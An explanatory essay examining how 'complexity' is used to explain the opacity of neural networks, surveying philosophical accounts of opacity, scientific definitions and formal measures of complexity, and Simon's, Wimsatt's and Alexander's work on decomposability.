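# What "complexity" means when it is used to explain why AI systems are opaque

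## The claim that AI systems are opaque because they are complex

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that a person cannot say how or why the system produced its output, even when nobody is withholding information. This affects the people who build and study these systems as well as those who use them. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, reports that doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs that don't explain their diagnoses, even when the programs reduce error. Creel also describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who disliked a plan to let neural networks help discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions each second, because nobody could later reconstruct why a particular collision was kept or discarded.

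The usual explanation for the opacity of AI systems is that they are complex. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the opacity of "black boxes" to "their high complexity" and to the fact that developers train them instead of programming them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on methods in astronomy, gives much the same reason. But "complex" can refer to how many parts a system has, how those parts affect one another, how sensitive its training is to small differences, how long a full description of it would be, or how much computation an explanation would take. A system can be complex in one of these senses and simple in another, so whether complexity explains opacity depends on which sense is meant.

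### What a neural network is

Neural networks are the AI systems that people most often describe as opaque. A network is a mathematical function made up of many small calculations, each done by a "unit". A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule called the activation function to the sum. Its output is φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where x₁ to xₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the constant and φ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

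The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or "not a cat". The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network with at least two hidden layers is called a deep neural network.

The activation function has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without this bend, a stack of layers would do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. Each bend is easy to understand on its own. Søgaard (2023), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares a common kind of activation function to a simple tax system in which a rate applies only above a threshold. The paper works through an example with two steps. The first turns a number x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result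 by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Together the steps return x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for anything higher. Most people could check this on paper. A large network chains together vastly more of these steps, and each one feeds into many others.

Developers set a neural network's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. They choose the arrangement of the layers, start the weights at random values and collect examples with known answers. They also choose a loss function L, a formula that turns the gap between the network's answer and the correct one into a single number. For every weight w, a procedure called back-propagation then calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The computer moves each weight a small step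 in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, on one small batch of examples after another.

Creel points out that two algorithms are involved. People wrote the learning algorithm and can explain each line of it. The learned algorithm, which labels photographs "cat", exists only as the values of the weights at the end of training.

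### Why seeing every parameter is not enough

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (2026). At one parameter per second, a person would need nearly 89,000 years to read them.

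Even with enough time to work through a neural network's calculations, a person would generally not know what its weights represent. In an ordinary linear regression, each coefficient applies to a named quantity. If a formula for rent adds a fixed sum for each square metre of floor space, anyone can see what floor space contributes. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) contrasts regression with neural networks. A network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because all its weights can be inspected and a computer can calculate with them. Yet its logic is "largely semantically unintelligible", because in general nobody can translate the mathematical expression into statements about the thing that the network models. A weight in a hidden layer links intermediate numbers that have no names. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar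 explanation, saying that older machine learning used attributes people had defined, whereas deep networks form features that people cannot readily interpret.

Creel distinguishes tracing a network's computation from explaining it. Given the weights and a new image, a patient person could follow the response of every unit in a modest network and correctly predict its output, but might still have no idea why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about water. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it without already having those concepts.

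The philosophers Søgaard and Creel would both call a neural network complex, but they disagree about how its complexity makes it opaque. Søgaard stresses that everything a network does while producing an output is explicit and that someone could, in theory, print it out. On this view, the only obstacle is that there are more computations than a person can grasp. Creel holds that a further obstacle would remain even if a person could check the computations by hand, because they could know every step and still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result.

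### What opacity is

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company keeps its code private, as Fleisher notes of some programs that recommend sentences to courts. The second is lack of technical skill, since someone who cannot read code will understand little of even a simple algorithm. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of variables at once, and what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

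Publishing a system's details removes the opacity caused by secrecy, and teaching people removes the opacity caused by lack of skill. Neither removes the opacity caused by the mismatch between how a network computes and how people reason, which is why releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did not make the model understandable to its engineers or to anyone else. When philosophers say that networks are opaque because they are complex, they usually mean this mismatch.

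An older definition, by Humphreys, comes from the study of computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the "epistemically relevant" parts of it at that time, meaning the parts that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person and on what counts as relevant. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

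Humphreys thought that most simulations were essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are "so fast and so complex" that nobody can in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel rejects the part about speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards. Without speed, the explanation rests on "so complex" alone. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later used a different term, "representational opacity", for deep networks. It refers to the worry that a network's internal representations may not correspond to any familiar concept, which is a different problem from having too many steps to follow.

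Creel's own account divides the matter by what a person might know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote them, because programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they ran the same calculation through two separate packages and compared the results.
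- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the program would reveal it.

A person can have any one of these without the others. For neural networks, the most serious gap is functional, because engineers know the algorithm that trains the network but not the algorithm the network learns.

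Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a certain input leads to a certain output. It is *training-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Søgaard argues, from a test on simpler models, that the two kinds of opacity have different causes.

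The words "in general" matter in both definitions because, as Creel observes, someone might trace a single easy case, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, and this would hardly make the whole system transparent. The word "inspect" is less clear. Søgaard sets only a loose limit, late in the article, when he equates inference-opacity with being more than a person can grasp "in a reasonable amount of time". A network could be opaque to an expert after an hour and much less so after a year, and it is unclear from this phrase which amount of time is reasonable.

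### What "high complexity" leaves open

Fleisher's abstract has only one sentence on the cause of opacity, and he aims to defend methods of explaining AI, not to analyse complexity, but his wording is typical. In the body of the article, he applies the word "complex" to the function that a system computes, to the structure of the network (which can have hundreds of billions of connections), and to the features of the world that the network tracks.

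A system's structure can be far more complex than its function. For example, a network with a billion weights gives the same answer to every photograph if every weight in its last layer is zero. An expert who noticed the zeros could explain every output without examining the rest of the network.

They would also hinder a person in different ways. An enormous structure takes too long to go through, while a complicated function may have no short summary, however long anyone studies it. Complicated features of the world would remain a problem even if people understood the network better. Fleisher grants that people might one day learn exactly which features a network tracks, and which units track them, and still find those features "inscrutable or gerrymandered".

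The other half of the sentence, that developers train these systems instead of programming them, explains their opacity no more clearly. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules that a computer derives from data, is also trained, yet anyone can read it. Climate models are opaque even though people program them. Fleisher says only that complexity and training both contribute to opacity, and these cases are consistent with that. But the decision tree shows that training alone is not enough to make a system opaque, and "high complexity" does not identify what else is needed.

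Explaining opacity by complexity can also be circular. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* attributes opacity to models' "complexity being beyond our comprehension". If "complexity" only meant being hard to comprehend, this would mean that people cannot understand the models because the models are hard to understand. The paper avoids this circularity by first stating, following Humphreys, that the models involve more relevant computational steps than a human can follow. Many writers use the word without adding an explanation like this.

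### Four questions to ask

Anyone who meets the claim that a system is opaque because it is complex can put four questions to it.

1. **What is complex?** It might be the trained model, the process of training, the software around the model, or the task. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes a similar ambiguity in "opacity" itself, which some writers apply to the computation and others to the model that the computation serves.
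2. **By what measure?** A count of parameters and a test of sensitivity can rank the same two systems differently. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit here: it takes complexity to involve sensitive dependence on initial conditions, feedback and context sensitivity, and uses these to explain why the learning process is opaque.
3. **For whom?** When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argued that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, a reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. A refrigerator is a mystery to most owners and not to a repairer.
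4. **What exactly does it prevent that person from doing?** Tracing a computation, predicting an output, explaining it, correcting a fault and contesting a decision are different tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Computer Weekly quotes, warns that the behaviour of general-purpose models is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Prediction can succeed where explanation fails: Creel cites a political model that forecasts elections from the state of the economy without showing why the two go together.

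Søgaard also ends by calling networks "too complex", but can answer all four questions. The trained model is complex while it produces an output, and its complexity is measured by the number of computations. The people in question are human experts, who cannot say on inspection why the output followed from the input. A critic can therefore look for a very large network that experts can explain at a glance. The network with zeros in its last layer is an example, though a contrived one.

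## How science and the philosophy of science define complexity

Researchers have proposed definitions and measures of complexity for more than seventy years but have not agreed on one. Some definitions list the features that a complex system must have, while others give a formula that assigns a number to an object. A writer who calls a neural network complex may have any of these in mind.

### Weaver's division

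*Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) divides scientific problems into three types: simplicity, disorganised complexity and organised complexity. A problem of simplicity has two variables, or at most three or four. Nineteenth-century physicists could predict the path of one ball on a billiard table and, with much more effort, the paths of two or three. The theory still holds for ten or fifteen balls, but the calculations take too much work to be practical.

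With millions of balls the problem gets easier again. Nobody can trace a single ball, but statistical mechanics gives the average number that hit a stretch of rail each second and the average distance a ball travels between collisions. Weaver called this disorganised complexity, because the averages hold only while the balls move in a "helter-skelter" way. If someone lined the balls up parallel to one rail and set them all rolling straight ahead, they would never collide, and the statistical methods would fail. Life insurance works for the same reason, since a company knows how often deaths occur even though it cannot foresee any one customer's death.

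Organised complexity covers problems in which a sizeable number of factors depend on one another in an orderly way. Weaver's examples include what a gene is, why an evening primrose opens when it does, and what sets the price of wheat. The older methods cannot handle this many variables, and averaging does not work because the variables are too ordered.

On this view, the number of parts doesn't determine how hard a system is to study, since a million balls are easier to deal with than fifteen. Likewise, a neural network's weights are random numbers before training, and a few statistics describe them well. Training organizes the weights without changing their number, and the same statistics then leave out whatever makes the network answer "cat".

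### Lists of features

Weaver gave examples of organisation but no test for it. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) looked for one by examining the features that scientists most often mention. They checked whether each feature is necessary, meaning that every complex system has it, or sufficient, meaning that everything that has it is complex. The check was needed because scientists defined complexity differently. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of how several sciences use the idea of emergence, Ladyman and colleagues pointed out that the survey articles in a 1999 special issue of *Science* on complex systems each used different properties to define complexity.

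Ladyman and colleagues found that few of the features they examined were necessary or sufficient for complexity. Nonlinearity, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes, is neither. Feedback is not sufficient. A large number of interacting parts seems necessary but is not sufficient, since a gas has that and they don't count a gas as a complex system. They treat some kind of spontaneous order, meaning order that no central controller imposes, as necessary. They defined a complex system as many elements whose disordered interactions produce robust organisation and memory. In the published version, *What is a Complex System?* (2013), they concede that their conditions "may not be jointly sufficient for complexity".

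Two of the three authors later developed the account in a book, and Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, summarise its framework. They separate the conditions that give rise to complexity from the products that emerge when those conditions hold:

- The conditions are many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and an openness to the environment that keeps the system out of equilibrium.
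- The products are nonlinearity, self-organisation, robust order, robust function, nested structure, modularity (a division of labour among parts), memory and adaptive behaviour.

A system is complex if it meets all five conditions and shows at least one product. A column of army ants is an example. Each ant avoids collisions and responds to the scent that other ants left nearby, so what it does now depends on what its neighbours did earlier. This feedback produces traffic lanes that no ant planned. A computer simulation with only these rules also produced the lanes.

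The test is clear, but the same two authors don't apply it consistently. In *What Is a Complex System?*, a review of their book, Kinney finds that the book treats robustness as necessary and disorder as unnecessary. In the article, disorder is one of the five conditions and robustness is an optional product. The article also gives the universe as an example of a complex system, though it is hard to see what environment the universe could be open to. Henschen (2021), in *Complexity Features, (Putative) Truisms, and the Ising Model*, discusses magnets, which many physicists regard as complex systems. At some steady temperatures a magnet is in equilibrium, so it would fail the test until someone heated or cooled it sharply.

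The list also leaves out chaos, which many physicists and engineers would mention first. Chaos, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions, means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Henschen reports that the book omits it because chaos is a feature of some deterministic systems, while many complex systems involve chance, and because some chaotic systems, such as a chaotic pendulum, are not complex. The omission matters for the debate about AI because the 2026 paper that attributes the opacity of learning to complexity relies partly on sensitive dependence.

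In *What is a Complex System, After All?*, Estrada (2023) rejects defining complex systems by a list of features. Words like "many" and "robust" set no threshold, and Estrada asks whether a brain divided into two hemispheres stops being complex because it has only two parts. He also gives a counterexample to the 2011 definition. When a gas crystallises, many elements that had been moving in disorder settle into a structure that survives a wide range of temperatures. If the crystal is dissolved and forms again, it takes the same shape, which looks like memory. The crystal fits the definition, yet hardly anyone would call it a complex system. Ladyman and colleagues could reply that molecules in a finished crystal interact in an orderly way, but the crystal's order emerged from disorder, which is how they describe the order in complex systems.

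Under Estrada's own definition, a system is complex if its parts make the whole what it is and the whole makes the parts what they are. A cat, for example, becomes a social animal in a colony, a pet in a household and a predator in a food web. A spark plug remains a spark plug whether it is in an engine or a box, so an engine is complicated but not complex. The same is true of an aircraft.

Estrada's definition avoids the question of how many parts are enough, but it depends on what counts as a part's identity. A cat in a colony is still a cat. Oxygen molecules in a gas change each other's speed and direction when they collide, so the philosopher Michael Strevens classes gases as complex systems. Estrada replies that the molecules are still oxygen. Someone has to decide that "predator" is an identity and "fast-moving" is not, and the definition gives no rule for deciding.

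Mazzocchi (2025) concludes in *An Investigation Into the Notion of Complex Systems* that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions for complexity will be found. Living organisms, ecosystems, societies and heated fluids that organise themselves into hexagonal cells share many features, but they combine them differently and have no common essence. Kinney similarly calls complexity a "cluster concept", one with clear examples, such as an ant colony, but no exact boundary.

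### What the formal measures count

Mathematicians and physicists have also proposed formulas to measure complexity. Wiesner and Ladyman argue that each formula measures some feature of complex systems rather than complexity itself.

**Shannon entropy** measures uncertainty about a source's outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has zero. Entropy is a property of the source's probabilities, not of any one sequence of results.

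**Kolmogorov complexity** applies to a single object, written as a string x of zeros and ones. The complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a short program can print 0 a million times.

Random strings have the highest K because they contain no pattern that a program could use, so the program has to include the string itself. Counting programs shows that almost all strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, because programs are strings of bits too. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

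This makes K a poor match for the ordinary meaning of complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, object that the record of a million coin tosses gets an enormous score although it has almost no structure. To deal with this, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed **effective complexity**, which separates an object's regularities from its random details and measures only the regularities.

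Ay and colleagues define the idea exactly. In their definition, a theory E of where x came from assigns a probability to every possible string. The theory has a description length K(E), and its entropy H(E) measures the uncertainty it leaves. The total information is Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E). A theory is good if x is a typical outcome under it and its total information is not much larger than K(x). The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

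For a million coin tosses, one good theory is "all strings of a million bits are equally likely". It takes very few bits to state and has an entropy of a million bits. Another good theory is "the string is exactly this one", which has no entropy but takes a million bits to state. Description length plus entropy is about the same for both, so the definition uses the theory with the shorter description, and the string counts as simple. A million zeros also count as simple, because a short theory predicts them exactly. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), things score high when they result from definite rules together with many historical accidents. A trained network seems to fit that description, since a short learning rule produced it from random starting weights and a particular set of examples.

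Some objects follow from a short rule but take a great deal of work to produce. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticises effective complexity because it can give a highly organised object of this kind a low score. **Logical depth**, introduced by the computer scientist Charles Bennett, measures the work. It is the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than K(x), where the user chooses s. Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate it with a protein. A long, fast program could print the position of everything in the protein, while a far shorter and much slower one could calculate the structure from quantum chemistry. Depth measures the running time of the slower program. A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because their shortest programs do little more than print. Ay and colleagues proved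 that once a string's effective complexity passes a certain threshold, its logical depth must be astronomically large.

**Computational complexity**, also called computational hardness, is a property of problems, not objects. It is the rate at which the work needed to solve a problem must grow as the input gets larger. Finding the largest of n numbers takes n − 1 comparisons, so a list twice as long takes about twice the work. Listing every group that n people could form takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so each extra person doubles the work. As this second example shows, a problem can be hard even if its statement is short.

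Several of these measures have little practical use. No program can calculate K for every string, although file-compression methods give rough estimates. Effective complexity and logical depth both rely on K, and Wiesner and Ladyman describe them as thought experiments. They say that asking someone to find the right theory for a rain forest leaves too much unspecified.

### Three systems compared

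The measures disagree even about very plain cases. Consider three systems:

- a table of a million random entries, each a 0 or a 1 from a coin toss
- the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1−x), and then does the same to the result, again and again
- a trained network that sorts photographs, with a million weights of 16 bits each, in which numbers pass once from the first layer to the last

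The logistic map is chaotic. A starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.9996, 0.0016 and 0.0064, while 0.52 leads to 0.9984, 0.0064 and 0.0254. The two sequences still look close, but after ten steps the first is at about 0.530 and the second at about 0.996. On average, a small error doubles with each step, so even a starting value measured to fifteen decimal places gives no useful forecast after about fifty steps.

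| | Random table | Logistic map | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | A million entries | One number | A million weights |
| Interaction | None; changing one entry leaves the rest alone | The number feeds back into itself | Extensive; changing one weight can alter every later layer |
| Description length | About a million bits | One line of algebra | At most about 16 million bits, possibly far fewer |
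| Predictability | Nobody can guess an unseen entry better than chance | Good for a few steps, then poor unless the start is exact | A computer that has the weights can calculate any output; a person without one usually cannot |

The random table and the network have the same number of parts but differ the most in how much those parts interact. The logistic map has the fewest parts and the shortest description, yet its long-run behaviour is harder to forecast than the output of the network, which a computer can simply calculate. No single ranking of the three from simple to complex fits all four rows.

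The network's description length is uncertain because there are two ways to describe it. One is to list the weights, which takes 16 million bits. The other is to give the training program, the starting weights and the training examples, and let a computer repeat the training. If the examples are photographs, this second description may be longer than the first. If a short formula generated both the examples and the starting weights, the second description could be tiny, and the network would have a very low Kolmogorov complexity despite its million weights. Unless a faster program of about the same length exists, the network would also be logically deep, because recovering the weights would take as much computation as training did.

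Wiesner and Ladyman's five conditions give a different result again. The random table fails because its entries don't interact, and the logistic map fails because it has only one element. The network has many elements and interactions, but its weights no longer change and numbers pass through it only once, so it has no feedback. Training does have feedback, since each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one left. Wiesner and Ladyman distinguish a complex system from the fixed order it produces, as with a beehive and its honeycomb. By this standard, the training process is a better candidate than the finished network, which is more like the honeycomb. A language model that writes one word at a time is a less clear case, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

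### Whether complexity depends on the observer

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same measure, because people can describe one system in several ways. A box of gas has about 10²³ degrees of freedom, the independent quantities that fix its exact state. Kinney notes the book's observation that a model with three degrees of freedom can still describe the gas. Whether the gas is complex seems to depend on what someone wants to know about it, such as its pressure or the path of every molecule.

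In their book, Ladyman and Wiesner defend realism, the view that nature itself divides into complex and non-complex systems. They argue mainly that systems from quite different sciences show the same patterns of behaviour, which would be surprising if "complex" were only a label. They contrast realism with pragmatism, the view that complex systems have nothing in common except that similar mathematical methods work on them, and with nihilism, the view that scientists should stop using the term as if it were well defined. Kinney objects that they never say why realism is better than pragmatism, and raises the possibility that a complex system is whatever complexity researchers find interesting enough to study. Henschen adds that a realist must give sufficient conditions for complexity and show that they hold independently of scientific practice, and he finds neither in the book.

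The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen included the observer in his definition of complexity. According to Mazzocchi, Rosen called a system simple if one description can capture it, and complex if it needs several that nobody can derive from each other or merge into a larger one. Biologists studying a cell, for example, may draw one network of its chemical reactions and another of the proteins that bind to each other. Mazzocchi, citing the philosopher Sandra Mitchell in support, holds that no such model gives a complete account. He therefore treats complexity as having two aspects, the features of the system and its relation to whoever is studying it. In their work on how systems divide into parts, Herbert Simon and William Wimsatt raise the related question of which divisions are useful.

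The formal measures depend on the observer to different degrees. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a translator that lets programs written for one computer run on another. If translators in both directions take 10,000 bits, the score of the million-bit random table can change by only about 1 per cent, but the score of the logistic map, which takes one line, could change by a large factor.

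Effective complexity leaves more to choice, because someone has to decide which regularities matter. Gell-Mann and Lloyd tried to limit this choice by preferring the theories with the least total information and, among those, the one with the shortest description. But they saw that this was not enough, writing, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" (quoted in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, 2010). The person using the measure has to supply the other conditions.

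Once someone has fixed a language, a level of detail and a question, a claim about a network's complexity can be true or false. Similarly, a person chooses whether to ask about the pressure of a gas or the path of each molecule, but it is a fact about the gas that a few quantities are enough to calculate its pressure.

*Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) notes that when people use "complex" for a quality rather than a quantity, the word has to do with their ability to understand: "we understand simple systems, but not complex ones". Explaining opacity by complexity in this sense is circular, because calling a system complex already means that people don't understand it.

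## How architecture and engineering define complexity

Architects and engineers mostly call a structure complex when the person designing or repairing it has trouble keeping track of it. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defined complexity in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which a design is hard to understand and verify. Using this definition to explain opacity is therefore circular. *Complexity in Biological Organization* quotes a similar definition and dismisses it as self-evident. More useful definitions in these fields name a structural feature, such as how parts group together, and show how it limits what a person can know.

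### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The most influential account is *The Architecture of Complexity* by Herbert Simon (1962), who studied organisations and problem solving. It roughly defines a complex system as one with a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. Simon was mainly concerned with what Weaver had called organised complexity.

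Simon noticed that complex systems often consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, combines ten groups into a larger one, and combines ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the group he is working on. If each part he adds carries a 1 per cent chance of interruption, Tempus finishes fewer than 50 watches in a million attempts, while Hora, facing the same odds, finishes nine groups out of ten.

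Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora per watch, but the ratio is nearer 2,000. On average, Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Either ratio supports Simon's conclusion that systems with stable subsystems can form far more quickly, which is why he expected most complex systems in nature to have them.

A system is also easier to understand if its subsystems interact only weakly. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For the same temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and not directly between cubicles that share no wall. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the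 temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, but the whole building takes days.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups that behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. In a building, for example, a room's temperature depends over time on the average temperature of the room next door, not on the temperature of each cubicle in it. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

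Near-decomposability greatly reduces what a person has to examine to understand a system. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact. If parts interact only inside nested groups of ten, as in Hora's watches, there are only 4,995 pairs, counting pairs of groups as well as pairs of parts. Two systems of the same size can therefore differ a hundredfold in the number of pairs a person has to examine.

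Simon concluded that complex systems without this structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory or calculation than people have. He left open how far people understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, and how far they fail to notice the parts that aren't. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) treats the theory as a reason for confidence that people can understand complex things. But if people tend to notice the systems that divide neatly, their past successes are weak evidence that they can understand a system that doesn't. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces networks that divide neatly.

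### When the parts do not line up

Simon assumed that an investigator can tell what the parts of a system are. The philosopher William Wimsatt questioned this assumption in *Complexity and Organization* (Wimsatt, 1974). He started from Simon's remark that a person may believe that everything can be explained by its parts and still, in practice, have to study wholes. He asked which features of a system force people into this position.

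Wimsatt starts from the fact that people can divide one system in several ways. A geologist could divide a piece of granite by chemical composition, density or how well each region conducts heat, and the boundaries would fall in nearly the same places. Dividing a fruit fly into organs, cell types or chemical processes gives different boundaries, so Wimsatt called the fly descriptively complex. A system is interactionally complex if causes also run across these divisions, so that nobody can solve a problem by working within only one of them.

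One kind of complexity can occur without the other. Overlapping divisions become an obstacle only when someone has to use several of them at once. A country's postal and electoral districts may overlap in a confusing way, but election officials can count votes without the postal map.

Wimsatt later added, in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), that a system may be simple for some purposes and complex for others, since different purposes raise different problems. A surgeon who sets a broken bone can rely largely on anatomy. A doctor who wants to know why the bone broke so easily may have to combine anatomy with hormones and genes.

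Wimsatt also adopted a classification by the biologist Richard Levins, which separates systems by how their parts contribute to the whole:

- In an aggregate system, the property of interest is a total or an average of the parts' properties. The weight of a heap of sand is an example.
- In a composed system, such as an electrical circuit, the arrangement matters, but an engineer can fully specify each part by studying it alone.
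- In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to say what the relevant parts are.

A simple oscillator is a composed system. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate by themselves, but they do when someone connects them in the right way to a voltage source, and engineers can use theory to calculate the frequency from the properties of the parts. So there need be nothing mysterious about a whole that does something none of its parts can do. Wimsatt worried that habits investigators learned from engineered devices might mislead them when they study evolved systems. A trained network does not fit neatly into either group, because engineers choose its units and layers but not the roles the units come to play.

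William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined this kind of failure in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a study of how biologists and psychologists find mechanisms. Investigators usually break an activity down into simpler operations and assign each operation to a part. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* gives the example of scissors, whose blades, handles and screw each have a plain job and together explain how the scissors cut.

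One of Bechtel and Richardson's cases is fermentation. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, "zymase". Biochemists later found that fermentation is a long chain of reactions involving many enzymes, in which some steps supply substances that others need. Buchner was right that the process had a chemical mechanism, but no single part of the yeast performed it.

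The biochemists could still recover by looking for smaller operations and the links between them. The strategies fail altogether when each part's behaviour depends so much on the others that studying it alone shows little about what it does in the system. Bechtel and Richardson thought the small artificial neural networks of their day might be like this, because many units contributed to each task and no unit had a task of its own.

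### Trees and overlaps

*Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), by the architect Christopher Alexander, treats a design problem as a list of requirements, some of which conflict with or support each other. For a village in India, he listed 141. No designer can consider so many at once, so Alexander used a mathematical procedure to split them into groups with as few links between groups as possible. The designer would then solve each group nearly on its own and combine the solutions.

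A year later, Alexander (1965) attacked planners in *A City is Not a Tree* for dividing cities in much the same way. He describes a city as a collection of sets, each containing things that work together. At one street corner in Berkeley, people waiting at a red light read the newspapers in a rack outside a drugstore. The rack belongs to two sets, one with the light and the pavement and the other with the drugstore and its entrance.

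Alexander uses two terms to describe how such units relate. A collection of sets is a *tree* if any two sets in it are either completely separate or one inside the other. It is a *semilattice* if the part shared by any two overlapping sets is also in the collection. Every tree is also a semilattice, because no two sets in a tree partly overlap. According to Alexander, planned towns such as Brasília and Chandigarh are trees, whereas older cities are semilattices with a great deal of overlap.

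He calculated that, with 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 sets besides the single elements, while a semilattice can contain more than a million. Both figures are correct. To build the largest possible tree, one joins two sets at a time until one remains, which takes 19 joins. The largest semilattice contains all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, or 1,048,555 without the empty set and the single elements.

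However, the figures are for the largest possible cases. A tree with one added overlap is also a semilattice but is hardly more complicated. Alexander's definitions also cover whether units overlap but not how strongly they affect each other. If the newspaper rack makes little difference to the drugstore, a planner could ignore the overlap, and the street corner would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

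Alexander thought that planners choose tree structures because of how the mind works. He asked readers to picture an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball. People can group them as fruit and sports balls, or as small round things and large egg-shaped things, but he claimed that nobody can picture both groupings at once. He also cited experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed people a pattern for a quarter of a second and asked them to draw it. Many drew overlapping shapes as separate ones. Because people saw the pattern so briefly, this does not show that they fail to understand overlaps when they have time to study a diagram. Alexander's own diagrams of overlapping sets are easy to follow.

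Harary and Rockey (1976) checked Alexander's use of graph theory and concluded that a city is neither a tree nor a semilattice, and they doubted that any general structure of this type would describe one. Alexander's more lasting point is that a description made of separate boxes can be clear but wrong, because the person who drew it left out the overlaps.

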